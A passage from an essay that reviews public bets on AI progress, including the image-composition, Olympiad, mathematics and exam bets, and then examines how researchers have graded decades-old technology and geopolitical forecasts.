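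Alexander didn't wait. In September 2022 he announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn three of the scenes correctly. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Many readers thought the pictures weren't good enough, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, showed them to ten of its raters. A majority accepted only the cat in a top hat. The raters split evenly on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought that the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim. The scores over the following years were:

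| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

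People argued about whether a globe was a bell and whether an orange ball was red, even though the terms had seemed precise. One prompt asked for a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat", and some raters noticed that either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. By late 2024 Alexander could no longer reach Edwin Chen, who had run the grading at Surge AI, so the bet lost its outside grader in less than a year. Gwern was still available to judge, and ruled in June 2025 that Alexander had clearly won, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

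Allowing ten tries per prompt made the test easier than it sounds. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture for any given prompt. It would have a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts, which was enough for Alexander to win. GPT-4o drew all five scenes on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won the bet but denies that AI has mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a company could have trained a model on similar scenes. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. It also failed on a harder prompt that Alexander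 wrote.

Training on the five prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus also found GPT-4o much better than DALL-E 2 on other prompts. For example, it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But Marcus is right that five scenes can't represent every scene someone could describe. Vitor believed that *truly* solving the problem would take something like human-level AI. He was wrong if GPT-4o solved it, but if it only got better at ordinary scenes, the bet didn't test his belief. Having Gwern hold a few secret prompts would have dealt with the worry about training data without any drawback.

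### A criterion met

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both research the dangers of advanced AI, looked for a prediction on which they clearly disagreed. They chose whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The Olympiad has its own graders and medal thresholds, so forecasters can use its criteria instead of inventing their own.

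They staked no money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit, which represents a factor of two, if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome 16% and Christiano 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of only 1.1. Under this system, someone who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after an AI won gold. A commenter thought that was far too big a change for one question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

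In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not arranged official grading and relied on three former medallists.

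The two forecasters had never quite agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the July contest. The difference could have mattered if a company had solved that summer's problems in November. Christiano said he would have given the looser, end-of-year version about a 10% chance. Shortly before the results came out, he explained how he would judge them. A system had to finish each day's three problems in 4.5 hours and submit a single proof per problem. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt.

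These conditions anticipated an objection from the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that a contestant who gets extra time, or who can quietly withdraw after failing, may win gold without deserving it. Tao declined to comment on any results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed in advance. His objection applies more to OpenAI's result than to Google's, because the Olympiad's own experts graded Google's proofs, though they couldn't check everything that happened before Google submitted them.

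Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals taught little about AI progress, mostly because that year's problems were unusual. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rates Olympiad problems for difficulty, gave five of the 2025 problems 25 or less and the sixth 50, a rating that only two other problems had received since 2000. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 a few months earlier and one rated 40 in 2024. The five easier problems therefore required no new ability, and the sixth was too hard for any system. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, since they got all five proofs right with one submission per problem.

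Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, because he thought a system without much ingenuity could win gold in the 10–20% of years when the problems suited it. But Epoch AI was asking how much the medals added to what people knew just before the contest, while Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement covered the years since 2021. If AI could already solve such problems by the spring of 2025, that doesn't seem to count against Yudkowsky's higher forecast.

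Yudkowsky won the comparison, but his forecast was not good. His Brier score on this one question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored a better 0.25. Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, and Christiano was more confident of that.

### Conceding early

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, mocked predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything. Tamay Besiroglu replied with an offer to bet. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 no AI would be able to write number theory papers on its own that were as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. These 3:1 odds imply a 25% chance of such papers. Litt was to judge their quality himself.

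Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months later, after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems in mathematics. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said no AI had met the terms yet but he expected one to do so very soon. Litt was the judge of his own bet, and there was no dispute because he ruled against himself. If he had ruled in his own favour in 2030, people would have had good reason to complain about the arrangement.

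Litt explained that he had underestimated the speed of progress, but he also thought he had misunderstood the task. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models turned out to be very good at a small part of what mathematicians do, and they made up for missing skills with superhuman ones, such as knowing almost the entire literature. He gave up his forecast but still thought AI lacked many of a human mathematician's abilities.

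If Litt had waited to concede, the word "autonomously" might have led to a dispute. When he made the bet, he thought it quite likely that AI would be *involved* in an *Annals*-quality paper by 2030, but quite unlikely that it would produce one alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came three months after he conceded, is surely good enough for the *Annals*. But Alpöge and Claude worked on it together, so a stubborn bettor could have argued that it didn't count.

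#### Seven milestones and a dishwashing robot

Besiroglu had himself lost a bet by expecting too little from AI. In 2022 he and Matthew Barnett offered to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by the deadline. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the events. Four were high scores on tests of knowledge, programming or mathematics, including Olympiad gold. Another was a training run that used a billion dollars' worth of computing. The last two were a Tesla that drove itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, and a robot that could wash dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person takes.

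Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 with a deadline of January 1, 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 with a deadline four years later. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The test of a robot at a dishwasher wasn't needed, because any two of the seven events were enough to decide the bet and AI looked likely to pass the written tests.

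The bet's structure made it riskier than the people who proposed it realised. If each of the seven events had a 25% chance and they were independent, at least two would happen 56% of the time, so someone who thought each one unlikely should still have expected to lose. The events were not independent, because faster progress in AI would make most of them more likely, and this would change the figure.

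Barnett blamed himself for expecting human-level AI too late and for not thinking carefully about the milestones. One of them was a score of 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. He had relied on descriptions of the problems as very hard and on a best score of only 6.9%, which came from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model. A few months after he made the offer, a Google model got about half the problems right. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one, but his median date for human-level AI moved only a few years closer.

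When Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 bet, Barnett said he was more likely than not to lose it. At 3:1 in his favour, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so offering the bet didn't mean he firmly expected slow progress.

#### Caplan doesn't concede

Bryan Caplan faced similar evidence and refused to concede. ChatGPT had got a D on his midterm exam in labour economics, and in January 2023 he bet Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms. Each side stands to lose $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. The terms don't state whether he gets this back along with Caplan's $500 if he wins, but otherwise he would have nothing to gain. Caplan grades the exams. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam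 with an earlier one.

Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-best result in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded its answers separately and also gave an A, though he wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet. Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had got into the training data. But GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90 on another exam, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. In *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan told The Guardian that he had never discussed the new exam online and that the result seemed genuine.

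In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that "Base rates have clearly failed me" but still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That's about right if the model gets an A on 90% of his exams, because it would then get fewer than five A's on six exams 11% of the time. With $1,000 in the pot, his chance was worth $100 to $150, and he added that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. The bet can therefore stay open until 2029, although Caplan already expected to lose it in 2023. At one point, traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance.

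Conceding a bet early is good evidence that someone has changed their mind, because they give up any remaining chance of winning. Refusing to concede is much weaker evidence that they haven't. Caplan held out for a small chance of winning, while Litt paid before anyone could prove him wrong. Anyone who counted only settled bets would record Litt as having lost the argument and Caplan as not yet having lost it.

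### Two bets still open

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made their bet on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. These odds imply a 91% chance (20,000/22,000) that AI will do at least eight. Marcus and Brundage rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, since anyone who puts the chance at 90% or lower should want Marcus's side of the bet.

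Four of the tasks are ones that an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film or learning a new video game. Two require an expert. They are writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at or near the limit of human ability:

- writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
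- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turning mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check

An AI that can do all six easier tasks still needs two of the last four. The proofs may be the easiest of these for AI, but an amendment requires a system to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. If one does, the bet could depend on whether AI can do one of the other three tasks, and success at two of those is a matter of taste. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. The panel can also count a task that nobody has attempted, if it thinks AI could do it with about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This protects Brundage from losing because no company tried to produce a screenplay with AI, but the judges would have to decide whether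 an attempt that nobody made would have succeeded.

The bet has about a year left. Even a clear result wouldn't cover everything people do, because Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. They also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser pays nothing extra but doesn't get to choose the charity.

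The other open bet is about how robots and AI affect jobs. In 2017 Robert Atkinson, who leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, bet the writer Calum Chace that US unemployment would be below 8% in 2035. ITIF gives the stake as $400, which will go to a research or education charity of the winner's choice. They bet through Long Bets, which requires equal stakes, so the implied probability is 50% however confident each man was.

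Atkinson argues that automation makes goods cheaper, and that people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. Chace, in *A long bet*, replies that earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, while AI will replace thinking and is improving exponentially. He expected machines to be 128 times more powerful after ten years and 8,000 times after 20. Even so, he thought the effect on jobs would only be "appreciable" by 2035, and that the full effect would probably come later. Atkinson could therefore win the bet and still be wrong about the longer run, just as someone who bet against chess computers in 1968 could have won and been wrong about later machines.

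An unemployment rate is easy to look up, but it can rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with robots. Covid pushed the US rate to almost 15% in April 2020, and the average for that year was just above 8%. A pandemic in 2035 could win the bet for Chace. The rate also counts only people who are looking for work, so if automation made millions of people give up looking, the rate might stay low and Atkinson would win. The writer Freddie deBoer included a second measure in a bet he offered Scott Alexander. According to Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, deBoer predicted that in February 2029 US unemployment would be no higher than 18% and that at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 would be working or looking for work. To win, he has to be right about these and several other conditions, and traders gave him a 61% chance.

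The Atkinson–Chace bet has another nine years to run, which is longer than most bets on AI last from start to finish.

### Who is missing from the record

A bet is recorded only if someone accepts it, and few people do. Caplan is known for his bet with Yudkowsky on the end of the world, and many of Yudkowsky's followers share his fears. Yet Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that for nine years nobody else tried to make the same bet with him. Greg Colbourn then took $250 from Caplan and promised to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Colbourn already had a similar arrangement with Bruce.

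Caplan takes the shortage of bettors as a sign that people who predict doom don't fully believe it. If they did, he says, they would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. But a pessimist can refuse to bet for other reasons. Someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 30% is very worried and would still lose money on average by promising to pay back double. Many people also dislike betting, or don't want to be in debt if they turn out to be wrong.

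The same few people made many of these bets. Caplan has made AI bets with Yudkowsky, Barnett, Colbourn and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Barnett has also bet with Ted Sanders, Helm-Burger and Tomás B., and Besiroglu has bet with Litt and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. Gwern reviewed Long Bets and judged the image bet. Most of these people read the same blogs and consider betting a good way to argue, so their wins and losses are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general, let alone the public, expected.

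The people who bet aren't always the best representatives of their side. Marcus was the best-known critic of AI's compositionality in 2022, but he stayed out of Alexander's bet because he thought it was a "stupid bet". Vitor, a commenter on the blog, took the sceptical side. After the bet ended, Marcus offered Alexander another bet, that simple failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That bet would have tested Marcus's actual argument, but the two men would first have had to agree on what counts as easy.

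Bettors also choose which claims to bet on, which biases the results. Yudkowsky picked the Olympiad from several of Christiano's predictions because he disagreed with it most. Christiano had first said that gold was much more than five years away. Within a week, after looking at some problems and the medal thresholds, he raised his estimate of its chances, although AI hadn't changed. Yudkowsky had found Christiano's weakest forecast, so the loss is weaker evidence about Christiano's other forecasts than a loss on a randomly chosen one would be.

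Selection explains at least part of Caplan's success as well. In April 2023 he told The Guardian that he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due. He looks for people who make exaggerated claims with too much confidence, and he bets that nothing dramatic will happen. Someone with a 90% chance of winning each bet would win 23 in a row only 9% of the time, so Caplan was probably choosing safer bets. A reader of *AI Bet!* pointed out that if 95% of new technologies disappoint, a person who always bets against them will nearly always be right but will miss every one that transforms the world. Caplan came to think that GPT-4 was one of these exceptions.

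Some disagreements never become bets because the two sides can't find terms that would settle them in time. Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with economic growth above 10%, and was willing to bet on it with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected AI to become dangerous before the economy grew that fast, but Christiano saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. They looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be settled sooner, and found nothing suitable. They put the Olympiad question on record, though it mattered much less to both of them, because they could agree on how to check it.

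### Ten years against 150

| Bet | Made | Final deadline | Length | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy–McCarthy | 1968 | 1978 | 10 years | Deadline passed, Levy won |
| Atkinson–Chace | 2017 | 2035 | 18 years | Open |
| Christiano–Yudkowsky | 2021–22 | 2025 | About 4 years | Criterion met in 2025 |
| Alexander–Vitor | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years | Judge ruled for Alexander in 2025 |
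| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer | 2022 | 2026 or 2030 | About 4 or 8 years | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Caplan–Barnett | 2023 | 2029 | 6 years | Not conceded when GPT-4 got an A |
| Marcus–Brundage | 2024 | 2027 | 3 years | Open |
| Litt–Besiroglu | 2025 | 2030 | About 5 years | Litt conceded in 2026 |

Levy's bet is the longest of those that have ended, and it would take 15 bets of that length in a row to cover 150 years. The open bets are also much shorter than 150 years. Kapor and Kurzweil's runs for 27 years. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes another, on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy for better or worse, which lasts until the end of 2044.

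The side that expected faster progress won all the bets in the table that ended after 2020. This is less impressive than it looks, because a bet that something will happen by 2030 can be won in 2026 if it happens by then, but can't be lost until 2030. The bets that finish early are therefore mostly ones in which AI advanced quickly, while those in which it advances slowly stay open. Leaving out the bets that were conceded early removes this bias, but only three remain: Levy's, Alexander's and the Olympiad forecasts. The side expecting faster progress won two of them.

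The same asymmetry would be extreme in a bet on human-level AI by 2176. Someone who bets that it will arrive could live to collect, but someone who bets against it can't win within a lifetime unless the other side concedes. A concession would be hard to justify, because even after 50 disappointing years there would be another 100 for human-level AI to arrive.

Settling these short bets also depended on the people who made them, whereas a judge in 2176 will have only the written terms. Alexander agreed to accept robots in place of humans and later withdrew his claim to have won. Christiano explained in 2025 what he had meant in 2021, and Litt decided that waiting for an actual paper was pointless. Chen became unreachable within a year, but Gwern was still available to give a ruling.

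## How technology forecasts of ten years or more have turned out

None of the AI bets that have ended ran for more than ten years, so evidence about longer horizons has to come from forecasts made decades ago, which several researchers have graded. In the main studies of technology forecasts, the share marked correct ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of that difference comes from how researchers graded the forecasts.

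### How to grade old forecasts

A study of old forecasts has five steps, and each can let in bias:

1. Collect the forecasts. People remember predictions that came true, so a collection of famous ones will look too good. Readers also disagree about what counts as a forecast. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave a language model a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, in which human readers had found 14 forecasts. The model listed 15 but left out four of theirs.
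2. Discard those that nobody can judge. This lets vague forecasters off. The forecasts that remain come from people who committed themselves, or concern things that are easy to measure, so they may not be typical.
3. Find out what happened. One working prototype proves that a technology exists, but a search that finds nothing may simply have missed it.
4. Grade each forecast. Graders know the outcome, so they may lean towards the reading that fits it. They also have to decide what to do with forecasts that were half right or came true late. Spicer's model agreed with the human grades on seven of the ten forecasts it could match, even after Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring the grades closer.
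5. Compare the hit rate with a baseline. Someone who only ever predicts that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years' time will have a perfect record and no skill.

Researchers often skip the last step, comparing forecasts with a baseline, because they lack the data. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people from the time of the forecast, but researchers can't go back and run one for, say, 1967. They can still extend an old trend, but only if someone was collecting the data at the time.

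### Four studies of technology forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

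Albright's threshold was stricter than it looks. A mark of 2 meant that the innovation had materialised, and 3 meant "not yet". If seven experts gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. To offset a 3, another expert had to find the forecast remarkable enough for a 1, so the marks mixed accuracy with impressiveness.

Muehlhauser accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which is ambiguous. But they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have put everything on the main list above 83%. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by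 giving every forecast 50%.

Kahn and Wiener denied they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks the denial applied only to their book's broad scenarios, and he concludes that they were hugely overconfident about the technologies.

Fye and colleagues (2013) found the lowest hit rate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises their results. Each forecast named the year of a technological event and counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year, so a 20-year forecast could be six years early or late. About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did. The 14% covers only horizons of 11 to 20 years, because Fye and colleagues removed longer ones as outliers.

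Muehlhauser commissioned the same group to study only long-range forecasts, which led to Mullins (2018). The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the method after seeing the results, though they ended up using a slightly different set of documents than planned. Grading the forecasts still took judgment. For example, one forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, and a grader has to decide whether an error of 4% counts as right.

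Both studies also compared the forecasters with random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find the comparison convincing. Random guessing is easy to define for a question with three possible answers, because a guesser will be right a third of the time. But nobody knows how often a technology made up at random would exist by a randomly chosen year.

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found the highest hit rate. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and took 81 forecasts from five sources, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, the system it described had passed its tests as a finished prototype, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They could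 also give partial credit, and the average grade was 0.76.

Some of these choices made the forecasts look more accurate. Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements, such as one about the "growing role of information", and counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed, even if no army had adopted it. They also left out important technologies that no source had foreseen, which they consider a serious limitation. Even an army that prepared for all 81 forecast technologies could be defeated by a technology that no one forecast.

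Other choices made the forecasters look worse. The grading took place by 2018, two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". The list also contains contradictions, because its sources disagreed. One source predicted no electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms by 2020, while another predicted one on an aerial gunship. The forecasts about lasers contain a similar contradiction. At least two of the nine forecasts about direct-fire weapons therefore had to be wrong, which helps explain why that category had the lowest average, 0.50.

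The reported accuracy also depends on how one counts the grades. Of the 81 forecasts, 81% got at least half credit and 73% got more than half. Kott and Perconti also give a figure of 89%, which counts forecasts that pointed to a field where research has advanced and is still going on. That test is very easy to pass. Fusion power would have passed it for most of the past 70 years, although it has never supplied electricity to homes.

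| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book | 33 years | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Events with a stated year | 11–20 years | Happens within 30% of the horizon either side of that year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from five sources | 20–29 years | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

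The two studies graded forecasts by different rules, so the gap between 14% and 76% doesn't mean that military forecasters are five times as good. If a forecast made in 2000 said a weapon would exist in 2020, and the weapon appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast right, while Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong because the weapon came 15 years early. If the weapon appeared in 2024, the grades would be reversed. The rule that Fye and colleagues used also becomes very loose at long horizons. Under it, Brooks's guess of 2200 would be right if human-level AI arrived at any time between about 2145 and 2255.

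In two studies, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's experts judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, against less than half in other fields. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. These comparisons are more reliable than the overall percentages because each uses one set of graders and one rule, so differences between studies can't explain the gap. Albright attributed the gap to steady improvements and falling prices in computing and communications, which were already under way in 1967 and gave forecasters a trend to extend.

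*Futurism's Track Record* describes futurists as fairly good at predicting what will become feasible but often too early in predicting when. This is an impression from reading many old predictions, not the result of a systematic survey. It would fit the difference between scoring forecasts on whether something exists by a deadline and scoring them on whether they name the right year.

### Political forecasts of up to 25 years

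None of these technology studies had stated probabilities to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts as a sideline to a larger project on political forecasting. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes, including successful secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

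They compared the forecasters with two baselines. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the frequency with which the event actually happened in that period, a number that nobody could have known in advance. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better:

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
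| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat the baselines and the non-experts at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, both groups beat the baselines, but expertise made no difference.

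Experts on nuclear weapons were less prone to false alarms than non-experts. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) found that experts had the same advantage at every threshold for raising an alarm, but again only for nuclear weapons.

In 1997, one forecaster wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that strong forces held most of them back. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

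The result is encouraging, since Tetlock had earlier written that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast anything beyond the obvious in geopolitics ten years ahead. But it depends on very few events. The five declarations behind the 12% in the table involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appear in both the 1988 and the 1997 questions. The significance tests also treat one country at three horizons as three separate cases, which makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is.

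Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions that gave forecasters a "sporting chance". They asked about things that change slowly, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so better conditions might have produced better forecasts. The study did not cover sudden inventions, which are harder to see coming than a weapons programme that already exists.

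Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters also had some trouble working out probabilities over long periods. An event with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). People who started at 10% or more usually raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this calculation implies. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

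### Three readings of the record

Muehlhauser concluded in 2019, before the 25-year scores were available, that there was little to learn from the record. Besides the vague wording and missing probabilities described earlier, he pointed to weak incentives. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check their forecasts. He also found that very few studies had a design that could show which methods worked, such as randomly assigning forecasters to different methods.

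Three years later Holden Karnofsky, Muehlhauser's colleague at Open Philanthropy, reached a more cheerful conclusion. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. He commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he chose them because people call them the "Big Three", and that they are famous for their stories, not for being right. Arb used only their non-fiction, and could obtain about a third of it in digital form.

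Arb marked each forecast right, wrong, or ambiguous or nearly right. Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages. The table covers forecasts with horizons of 30 years or more, and adds what happens if everything in that group counts as wrong:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving these out | Share right, counting these as wrong | Share right among difficult forecasts |
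|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's forecasting record, thought Clarke's "pretty solid overall" and considered Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" record and invites readers to judge the forecasts for themselves.

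Dan Luu, a software engineer whose dissent Spicer mentions, graded a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and was much less impressed. Among those with enough checkable predictions to score, the best got about 10% right. Luu also objected that Karnofsky had repeatedly rounded up toward the conclusion he wanted.

Luu grades predictions as written, so a near miss counts as wrong. He doesn't grade statements that something "may" happen, because they can't be wrong. Arb was more generous and gave Asimov credit for a passage in which he only asked how computers might affect professional sports. But near misses explain only a small part of the disagreement. If everything in Arb's middle group counts as wrong, the three writers' combined share of correct predictions falls from 44% to 37%, still far above 10%. Luu accepts that the three writers did better than his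 futurists even under stricter grading.

A person can get half their forecasts right by making easy ones, so Arb rated each forecast's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on. The table's last column includes only forecasts rated 4 or 5. Heinlein did far worse on these, as one would expect, but Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on them than on their forecasts as a whole. This could be luck, since the numbers are small, or hindsight, since a grader is more likely to consider a forecast prescient if it came true. Luu suspects that bold forecasters get too much credit, because often only their dull forecasts come true.

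How the forecasters were selected probably matters most. Luu's futurists made their names by predicting dramatic change, and people who do that may be unusually bad at forecasting. Karnofsky's three forecasters were writers who made predictions on the side. Luu also looked at a few people with deep knowledge of the technology industry, who did much better. But he picked them from memory and says this could bias the comparison.

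The three men also asked different questions. Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a grant-maker should rely on long-range forecasts and how to improve them, which a hit rate can't show without probabilities or a baseline. Karnofsky only wanted to know whether such forecasts are worthless. A hit rate near 50% on detailed forecasts is decent evidence that some aren't, although it would be better evidence if somebody had rated their difficulty without knowing the outcomes. Karnofsky also argues that today's AI forecasts should be more reliable because their makers work harder and state probabilities, but the grades given to three science-fiction writers' predictions can't support that claim. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if the forecaster guessed the number it depends on.

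### One forecast, five grades

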